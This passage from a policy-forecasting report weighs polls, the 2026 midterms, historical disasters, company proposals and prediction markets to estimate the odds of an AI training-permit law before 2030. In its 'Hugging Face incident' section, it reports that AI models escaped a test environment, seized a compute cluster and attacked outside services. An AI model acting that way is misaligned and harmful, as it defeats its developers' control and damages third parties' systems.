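Opinion matters more when voters care about the issue. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and law on 39 policies across the 50 states. State law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on issues that got more public attention. AI has had little public attention.

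*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A politician who ignores AI risk therefore loses few votes, even among people who believe in the risk. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) argues that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If that is right, Democrats could weaken the issue by making it a party cause.

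### AI and data centres in the midterms

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, but it is unclear how much AI had to do with it. The surveys seem to contradict each other:

- In an NBC News poll in October, 3 percent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue.
- In a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, 1 percent said AI drove their vote, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.
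- In the exit polls, a majority said data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out.

The difference is mostly in the questions. A voter can call five issues a "major factor" but can pick only one as the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) makes the same distinction, reporting that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. It also reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre nearby but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

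Local votes were much more one-sided. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures about data centres, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long Republican control. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and those who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. In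 Texas, for example, the defeated Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had also grown more sceptical of them before the election.

Democrats may still have gained an advantage on the subject. An exit poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, an advocacy group, found them 21 points ahead of Republicans on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). In September, the AP-NORC poll had found almost no difference on AI in general, with 23 percent trusting Democrats more, 21 percent Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

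Opposition to data centres is also weak evidence of demand for training permits. Reason describes electricity prices as voters' main concern about data centres, and a permit for a training run would not lower electricity bills. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026, while the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65 to 68 percent, which is within the margin of error. A local ban on data centres might slow AI development by limiting computing power, but it would not pass the enactment test.

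The election could still indirectly raise the chance of a permit requirement by making legislators less afraid of the AI industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into wins. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a new Congress could satisfy much of that demand with audits, liability rules or limits on data centres instead of permits.

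### How far polling should move the estimate

Gilens and Page's figures give a rough upper limit. A change with 80 percent support was about 1.4 times as likely to happen as one with a narrow majority (43 ÷ 30). Applied to the 4 percent estimate for a permit law from Congress, that gives:

0.04 × 1.4 ≈ 0.06

Even 6 percent is too high, because no poll shows that 80 percent of Americans want permits. The estimate for 2029 also assumed a 50 percent chance of a president and majorities open to a strict AI law, and that assumption already accounts for public opinion. Adjusting for the polls would count them twice, so 4 percent still seems right for Congress. The British and European estimates should not change either. The British government rejected a testing law in December 2026 despite years of polls in favour of one.

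New poll results could change the second judgment in the 2029 estimate, the 20 percent chance that leaders who want a strict law choose a permit over something weaker. The two most important results would be a majority that prefers approval before training to testing before release, and at least 10 percent of voters naming AI as their top issue. If both appeared by 2028, raising that chance to 30 percent would be reasonable, which would increase the 2029 estimate from 3 to 4.5 percent.

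## Whether incidents or company lobbying could bring a permit law

The estimates so far leave out the possibility of a major AI accident. Disasters have sometimes led to strict laws within a year, but Congress has tended to pass bills that were already drafted, and none of the main AI bills requires a permit for training. Allowing for an accident therefore adds only about 2 percentage points to the chance of a permit rule before 2030. Company lobbying has done little to raise that chance so far. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to be able to block training runs, but his plan does not clearly require approval before a run starts.

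### Four disasters and what followed

In the autumn of 1937, more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had mixed with a poisonous solvent and never tested for safety. About eight months later, in June 1938, President Roosevelt signed a new drug law. It required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they did not need the agency's approval. If the FDA raised no objection, normally within 60 days, sales could begin. A training law built this way would give the government a blocking power with a waiting period, and it would fail the enactment test.

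Congress required approval only after a second disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies before its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, and The Washington Post told her story in July 1962. That October, President Kennedy signed amendments that required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

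Drug trials are a closer parallel to training runs than drug sales are, because trials and training runs both happen before there is a finished product. Even today, an American company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the FDA objects.

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Interior Department already issued permits for offshore wells, so it was able to halt deepwater drilling within six weeks. A judge blocked the halt in June, and the department issued a revised one in July. It also wrote stricter safety regulations within six months. The House passed a drilling bill that summer, but the Senate never did. The halt ended in October, but the department did not approve another well of the kind it had stopped until late February 2011, which shows that an agency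 with permit powers can prolong a halt by being slow to approve permits.

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach in which hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans. Members of Congress held hearings and introduced broad data security bills, but none became law. A May 2018 banking law did make it free for people to freeze their credit files.

| Event | What existed beforehand | Time to the response | What the government adopted |
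|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Drug bills in Congress since 1933 | 8 months | Safety evidence before sale, with a power to object |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | A drug bill from earlier in 1961 | 11 months | Approval before sale |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | A permit system for wells | Under 6 weeks for the halt, 6 months for regulations | A temporary halt and stricter regulations, but no safety statute |
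| Equifax, 2017 | Competing bills | 8 months | Free credit freezes, but no data security statute |

### Why some disasters led to laws

Before both drug disasters, Congress was already discussing a bill, and an existing agency could run the new system. Senator Estes Kefauver wrote the 1961 bill largely to lower drug prices, but the final law dropped most of the price provisions and kept and strengthened the safety provisions. The victims were also easy to identify, and testing drugs before sale was an obvious remedy.

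After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department could act alone, which left Congress with less to do. After the Equifax breach, few people could trace a financial loss to it, and the company's failure to install a known software patch made the breach look like one firm's negligence. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state rules on data breaches, much as they now disagree about state rules on AI.

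These cases show how a disaster can lead to a law, but not how often that happens. People remember the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters partly because they changed the law, so a list of famous examples will overstate the chance of a strict response. A fair count would also include disasters after which proposed laws failed, such as the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012. Four months later, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed, although polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported expanding the checks.

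After an AI disaster, the most detailed bill available would be the FRONTIER Act or its successor. Congress would probably pass something like the bill's emergency power to halt a training run, perhaps with a lower threshold for using it. If officials already had that power, they could respond to an accident with an order, as the Interior Department did, and Congress would feel less pressure to create a permit system.

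### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of unreleased models when several copies broke out of the test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

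The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of models with similar motives might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be far above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic incident.

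So far, though, the incident is a near miss, without the deaths that pushed Congress to act in 1938 and 1962. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, but American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. Lawmakers could respond by requiring companies to report accidents during internal testing, which would be much easier than creating a permit system.

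### The employees' letter

On 28 July, about a week after news of the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the Institute for Progress later counted more than 1,300. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. By one count Mowshowitz cites, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind unit.

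The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not call for a slowdown now or mention permits. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, said that the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought that the vague wording was deliberate and right, because it let people with different views sign. But because supporters of permits and supporters of more research could both have signed it, the signatures are weak evidence of how many employees would accept a permit law.

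### Amodei's three essays

Amodei's proposals became stricter over the year. On 10 June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should regulate AI models much as it regulates airplanes. Models above a compute threshold would be tested independently for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Although this was a veto over release rather than a permit requirement for training, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Anthropic promised to put substantial money behind the proposal.

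His September essay called for a slower pace, with three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among democratic countries and their companies, and coordination with China. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. On 30 November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law based on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, set out the details:

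1. **Risk assessments.** A company must assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, must test frontier models. The government can block a release, an internal use or a training run that presents an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.
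3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether safety practices work.
4. **A speed limit.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen this waiting period.
5. **Pacing.** An agency can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

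The fourth principle is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. It restricts how a company uses a finished model, so it would not stop the company from starting another training run.

### How close the November plan comes to a permit

Parekh calls the second and fifth principles together "something close to a license to train". They would give the government more power than the FRONTIER Act, which allows an emergency order only when a catastrophe is imminent. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could stop a run if the developer's safeguards had fallen behind its models' capabilities.

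As described, the two principles amount to a power to block training runs rather than a permit requirement, because a developer can begin if the agency does nothing. The first requires a risk assessment at the start of training, but the company writes it and no official has to approve it. The second lets the government block a run.

The fifth principle might or might not lead to a permit requirement, depending on how Congress wrote it. In September Amodei had also suggested capping the computing power that a company uses for research on new capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds because, in Parekh's summary, they reward companies for making models safer instead of just slowing them down.

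But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it. An agency could test a partly trained model and stop the run midway, which would be a blocking power. Or the law could bar a company whose latest model crosses a threshold from starting a larger run until the agency has approved the company's safeguards. That would be a permit, and it would pass the enactment test.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government the power to block runs but thinks compute caps are a better way to control the pace. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that judgments about whether a model is safe enough would be disputed. He has a good point about enforcement, since officials can count chips more easily than they can assess safeguards. Under a cap, though, a company could start any run within its allowance without approval, so a cap would not be a permit.

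Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. But a federal bill that didn't preempt state laws would be harder to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### OpenAI and the Institute for Progress

OpenAI has asked for much weaker rules. In June, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic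 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what this system needs to work does not exist yet.

OpenAI used stronger language a few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under its second principle, progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026).

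A permit works similarly, because the developer has to make its case before going further. But the statement names no government role or means of enforcement, as Parekh notes, so a company could judge its own demonstration. Downes thinks the principles amount to no limits at all. That seems too harsh for a statement of principles, but a legislator would have to decide who judges the safeguards before turning the statement into law.

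The Institute for Progress proposes that officials first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would get incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. The institute wants any policy adopted now to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small, and to avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused. None of its 23 recommendations is a training permit. The institute also warns that a political backlash could produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on data centres. After a disaster, such a ban might draw support away from a permit law.

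| Proposal | What the government could do | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Block or reverse a release | The run goes ahead |
| Amodei, November | Block a release or a training run | The run goes ahead, unless Congress writes the fifth principle as a permit |
| OpenAI, June | Test a model and recommend changes | The run and the release go ahead |
| OpenAI, November | No role named | The run goes ahead |
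| Institute for Progress | Set thresholds and offer incentives | The run goes ahead |

### Would the rules entrench the leading companies?

Critics suspect Anthropic wants rules that will hold back its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. The government would require other companies to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. Trent (2026) makes a similar charge in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calling the word "frontier" a moat. A permit requirement would also let an established company keep selling its existing models while a new competitor waited for permission to train its first.

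David Sacks made the charge more specific in October. He said that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft's threshold was 10^25 operations. A run at that threshold would cost about $12 million to $24 million on the assumptions used earlier for a 10^26 run, and many start-ups can afford that.

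Amodei's supporters can reply that his November plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, as *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes. Anthropic has also, to its own disadvantage, delayed its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models.

The objection is strong against a threshold of 10^25 but much weaker against the FRONTIER Act's requirement of at least $1 billion in AI spending, which would exempt almost every start-up. Karpf worries that evaluators inside a company will end up serving its interests, as Enron's auditors in effect did, unless the government requires the checks and punishes violations. His conclusion doesn't count against permits either, because he wants more public enforcement and a permit system would provide it.

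### Can companies slow down without a law?

Sacks's argument that the companies can simply slow down has support in Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, so companies would pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

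The companies' actions partly support Sacks. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, though no law required either step.

But Anthropic's speed limit shows how little one company may be willing to do alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called the six-week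 training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Competitors that agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law. Congress could remove that obstacle without creating a permit system, and Saunders notes that it already had an antitrust bill of the kind the companies wanted. House leaders scheduled a vote on electricity costs instead. Liability is limited because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

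### Would China gain?

Trump and Johnson both warn that slowing American companies would help China. The argument is serious because the American lead is short. According to Parekh, Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each new generation of American models waited two months for a permit, and all other work stopped during the wait, the delays would use up a six-month lead after three generations.

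The real loss would be smaller, since much other research could continue. Amodei also argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions if it tightens controls on exports of chips and related technology. But he rejects a full pause because of the same concern about authoritarian states.

Lifland instead wants a deal with China, because he expects that making very capable AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the short lead could last. Both views suggest that long delays under an American permit system would be hard to sustain without Chinese cooperation. Of the three objections, this one probably matters most to Trump.

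### What 2026 produced in law

By 6 December, more than four months after the Hugging Face incident, Congress had enacted no AI safety law in response. Governments had responded only with the voluntary White House Accord, information requests from the European Commission and a British proposal for testing powers.

Four months is not unusually slow, since the 1938 drug law took eight. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress. If it passes, the incident may be part of the reason. But a law that responds to the incident could easily require only containment standards, incident reports and outside testing, without requiring permits.

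A major accident would put more pressure on governments. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that, before mid-2029, a frontier model clearly causes dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose there is then a 60 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU adopts a new binding rule on frontier developers in time, and a 15 percent chance that the rule requires approval before training:

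0.25 × 0.60 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02

This adds about 2 percentage points to the chance that at least one of the three enacts a permit rule. Even if a major accident were certain, the same assumptions would give only 9 percent. The 15 percent figure is low because the bills and proposals that lawmakers could adopt after an accident mostly rely on testing or blocking powers. If Anthropic or a senior senator published a bill that required approval before a run starts, doubling that figure would be reasonable.

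## What prediction markets say and how far to trust them

No open question on the main forecasting sites appears to match the enactment test. The nearest one, Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*, stood at 44 percent in April 2026, but only 22 people had traded on it and its wording is vague. An earlier question about licences, which forecasters put at 10 to 24 percent in autumn 2024, resolved no. Combining forecasts of weaker rules with a judgment about how many of those rules would include a permit suggests a roughly 5 to 13 percent chance of meeting the test before 2030.

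A prediction market turns bets into a probability. Traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20 percent. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold mostly uses a play currency called mana, written Ṁ. On Metaculus, which is not a market, users submit probabilities and the site combines them into a community forecast.

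### The licence question that closed in 2025

On 17 May 2023, the day after Altman's Senate testimony, Metaculus opened a question on whether the US or California would require licences to train large AI models before 2026. It was close to the enactment test, except that it counted a California law but not a European or British one. The background text, reproduced in Manifold's *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models*, cites Altman's proposal. The question included California because nearly all the leading developers had their headquarters there.

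Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) stood at 10 percent in October 2024, based on 43 forecasters. It was at 14 percent a month later, according to a link beside Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay*, and had dropped to 0.1 percent by October 2025. Manifold's copy of the question was higher, at 24 percent in September 2024 and 21 percent in June 2025, when it had 20 traders and Ṁ801 of trading.

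The licensing question resolved no, since neither California's SB 53 nor Biden's reporting order required a licence and Congress passed no licensing law. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* also resolved no, even though any binding federal statute on AI systems or their development before 2026 would have counted, a much lower bar than a licence.

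### What the Brier score shows

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The licence question gives these scores:

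| Date | Site | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Manifold | 24% | 0.058 |
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 10% | 0.010 |
| November 2024 | Metaculus | 14% | 0.020 |
| June 2025 | Manifold | 21% | 0.044 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | 0.1% | 0.000001 |
| December 2025 | Manifold | 2% | 0.0004 |

The last two scores are excellent, but those forecasts were easy because a licensing law would have had to be introduced and passed within weeks. The 2024 forecasts are a better test because they came more than a year before the deadline. Metaculus did better then, and Manifold's price was roughly twice Metaculus's forecast.

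One question can't establish which site forecasts better, though. When an event doesn't happen, the lower forecast always gets the better score, even if it was too low. Suppose the true chance in 2024 had been 20 percent. The expected scores would then have been:

Forecast of 10 percent: 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.170

Forecast of 21 percent: 0.2 × 0.624 + 0.8 × 0.044 ≈ 0.160

The forecast of 21 percent would have been the better one, but it would still have scored worse four times out of five. Separating skill from luck would take dozens of questions about AI laws, including some that resolved yes. A few have, including *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, which RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison wrote for Metaculus in 2023 and which resolved yes in July 2024.

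### Prices for licences, testing and other rules

Manifold's probability of a US licence requirement by 2028 has stayed high, at 39 percent in September 2024, 49 percent in February 2026 and 44 percent that April. The question resolves "yes" only if a US policy makes developers get a licence for frontier models, defined by their capabilities or by a compute budget, such as what $1 billion could buy in 2023.

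Several related questions are about weaker rules. Manifold traders gave an 82 percent chance that the US would require testing and evaluation of frontier models by 2028, but that market had only six traders in December 2025. Such a requirement is at least two rungs below licensing on the ladder, so the 82 percent should not be read as the chance of licensing. In April 2026, Manifold traders also gave a 20 percent chance of regulations or laws that make it "prohibitively difficult" to develop AI models in the United States by 2030. A strict permit system might meet that description, but so might a moratorium or very heavy liability. A permit system that approved runs quickly would not.

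Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Metaculus forecasters saw a 35 percent chance of a federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks before 20 January 2029. That is less than half of Manifold's figure for a similar rule, even though the Metaculus question allows more time.

Other questions cover only 2026. The one with the most participants, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, had 820 forecasters and was at 21 percent in July. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a copy of that question, was at 26 percent in May with 34 traders. Its definition of a safety requirement includes incident reporting, so even a law near the bottom of the ladder would count.

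Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) is stricter, requiring a new statute or final agency rule that imposes testing, licensing or other regulation on models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. The price was 35 percent on 17 June, with seven traders. One of them, apparently a bot, bet on "no" and put the chance at 15 to 18 percent. It reasoned that a final rule by December would already need a published proposal, and gave a statute only about 3 percent, but added that an incident could let an agency skip the usual public comments. This reasoning is a better guide than the price because it identifies the steps that would have to happen.

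The real-money markets on legislation were lower. On 3 June, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed Polymarket at 9 percent, and its *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed Kalshi at 17 percent. Both markets are broader than their titles suggest. According to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, Polymarket would count a law that only kept AI out of certain uses, such as dealing with customers. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* lists similar rules for Kalshi's market, which was at 32 percent in March.

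Kalshi also had a market on whether Trump would order a federal review of AI models before their release. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026) put the price at 55 percent on 9 May for an order before 2027. According to Octagon AI's summary of the contract, the review need not be mandatory, so Trump's June order, described in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), could arguably count even though its framework is voluntary.

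| Question | Price | Date | Participation | Weakest rule that would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licence by 2028 (Manifold) | 44% | April 2026 | 22 traders, Ṁ663 | A licence, loosely defined |
| US testing requirements by 2028 (Manifold) | 82% | December 2025 | 6 traders | Mandatory testing |
| US safety checks before 20 January 2029 (Metaculus) | 35% | August 2025 | – | Mandatory testing |
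| Prohibitive US rules by 2030 (Manifold) | 20% | April 2026 | – | Any rule with that effect |
| Binding rules for Mythos-class models in 2026 (Manifold) | 35% | 17 June 2026 | 7 traders, Ṁ3,800 | Any binding rule for these models |
| US safety statute or order in 2026 (Metaculus) | 21% | July 2026 | 820 forecasters | Incident reporting |
| US safety bill before 2027 (Polymarket, from ClearMarket) | 9% | 3 June 2026 | $99,000 | A ban on certain uses of AI |
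| US AI regulation before 2027 (Kalshi, from ClearMarket) | 17% | 3 June 2026 | $7,100 | A ban on certain uses of AI |
| Trump order on review before 2027 (Kalshi, from Octagon AI) | 55% | 9 May 2026 | $2,479 | Possibly a voluntary review |

All these prices are from before the November elections, so none reflects the Democratic majorities. That hardly matters for the questions that end this month, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January, but the prices for questions that run to 2028 or later may now be too low.

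Some markets concern restrictions on particular models or companies. In June 2026, Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) was at 52 percent with 23 traders, and Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* was at 40 percent with five. Both concern who may use a model, so a "yes" in either would resemble a release veto.

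24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported those odds on 10 October. Even if Anthropic had paused, the pause would have been the company's own decision, not evidence of a permit law.

### Why the prices can mislead

The clearest example of bad pricing is Manifold's market *When will a national law be in force in the US*. It covers laws or lasting executive orders that impose safety evaluations or licensing strict enough to bar a model from training or deployment. Traders bet on several deadlines, and in 2025 they put the chance of a law in force before 2029 at 69 percent but before 2030 at only 66 percent. Those prices can't both be right, because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. The prices for "before 2031" and "after 2030 or never" added up to 105 percent, though exactly one of them must happen.

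These prices were the same in April and December 2025. Only four people had ever traded, for a total of Ṁ121. In December the market price still implied a 34 percent chance that such a law would be in force before 1 January 2026, though none was close to passing. Nobody took the easy profit in mana available from correcting the price.

The licence market is only slightly better. Between February and April 2026 it gained one trader and Ṁ100 in trading volume, and its probability fell by 5 points. Its probability is also hard to reconcile with others on the same site. In February, the market put a licence by 2028 at 49 percent, while a related market listed on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* put an AI regulator modelled on the FDA by the end of 2027 at only 16 percent. Congress could give licensing to an existing department instead, but that doesn't seem likely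 enough to explain the 33-point gap.

Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That may be right for the site as a whole, but a market with 22 traders and a deadline years away may not be as accurate, because many of the site's other markets attract more traders and end sooner. Play money can work well when traders care about their reputations, but it gives them little reason to spend hours studying congressional procedure for a market that few people follow.

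Real money doesn't solve the problem if little of it is at stake. In May 2026 the Polymarket price for a safety bill fell from 30 to 23 cents in a day, and Orrery's *The market moved* puts the trading volume at $151.51. At another point that month, Orrery showed no trading in the previous 24 hours. Kalshi's market on pre-release review rose from 37 to 66 percent on 5 May, after reports that the White House was considering an order, and fell to 48 percent the next day. Quoting the price from one day rather than the other would have given a very different impression of the odds.

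Long deadlines add a problem that more traders might not fix, because a bet ties up money until the question ends. Suppose a permit before 2030 has a true chance of 5 percent but trades at 15 cents. A trader who notices can buy "no" shares for 85 cents each, with a 95 percent chance of getting a dollar back in three years:

0.95 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.12

An expected gain of 12 percent over three years is under 4 percent a year, about what US government bonds have paid recently with much less risk. The trader has no good reason to bet, so the price can stay at three times the true chance. Some exchanges reduce this problem by paying interest on open bets. On exchanges that don't, the prices of long-dated bets on unlikely events, such as a permit, tend to be too high.

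Vague resolution criteria can also raise a price, because more events might count as "yes". Manifold's licence question requires "a policy" but doesn't specify whether a company must get approval before a run begins. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, someone could argue that its disclosure statement was a licence, although it would fail the enactment test.

The criteria for the national safety law question have a similar weakness. The question's creator admits that some cases might come down to personal judgment and does not bet on it for that reason. An AI system wrote the criteria for the Mythos question, and Manifold tells readers to check them. Traders in such markets are partly betting on how someone will interpret the rules.

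Clear exclusions make a market's result easier to interpret. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025) specified that the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, did not count as AI regulation. Without that exclusion, traders who bet on yes could have claimed a win based on a law that does not regulate how companies train models.

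### Expert panels and AI forecasters

Neither superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) nor any expert panel appears to have published a probability for a training permit law. The closest forecast from a research organisation comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on a federal AI statute before 2026. The crowd's last forecast before the question closed was 1 percent, which would score 0.0001, but a forecast made that late doesn't show how well the crowd would do three years ahead.

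*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains part of the gap. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. A question about training permits depends on fine distinctions between approval, notification and blocking, so it is too specialised to attract many traders.

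Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Someone could ask such a system the enactment test in its exact wording at little cost, and repeat the question every week to see how its forecast changed in response to new bills and incidents. These forecasts would probably be more informative than a market with 22 traders.

But Alexander notes that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. One open problem is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a later event. A permit forecast depends on several such conditions, including who becomes president in 2029 and whether there is a major accident. Nobody would know until 2030 whether the forecast was any good, so for now an AI forecaster's estimate should count as one informed opinion.

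### The range for a permit before 2030

Unlike the enactment test, Manifold's licence question covers only the United States, has an earlier deadline, and doesn't clearly require approval before training. The first two differences should make its price lower than the chance of passing the test, and the third should make it higher. The market has so few traders that adjusting the 44 percent for each difference would give a false impression of precision.

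The Metaculus forecast for mandatory safety checks is a better starting point. A permit law would almost certainly require a safety check, so if that forecast is about right, the chance of a US permit by January 2029 should be below 35 percent. How far below depends on what share of laws requiring safety checks would also require approval before training. The earlier estimates of that share are 5 percent for Britain and 20 percent for a US government that wanted a strict law.

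For the low end, take the Metaculus figure and the smaller share:

0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02

For the high end, suppose that the Democratic majorities, the Hugging Face incident and the extra months in 2029 raise the chance of mandatory checks to 50 percent, and take the larger share:

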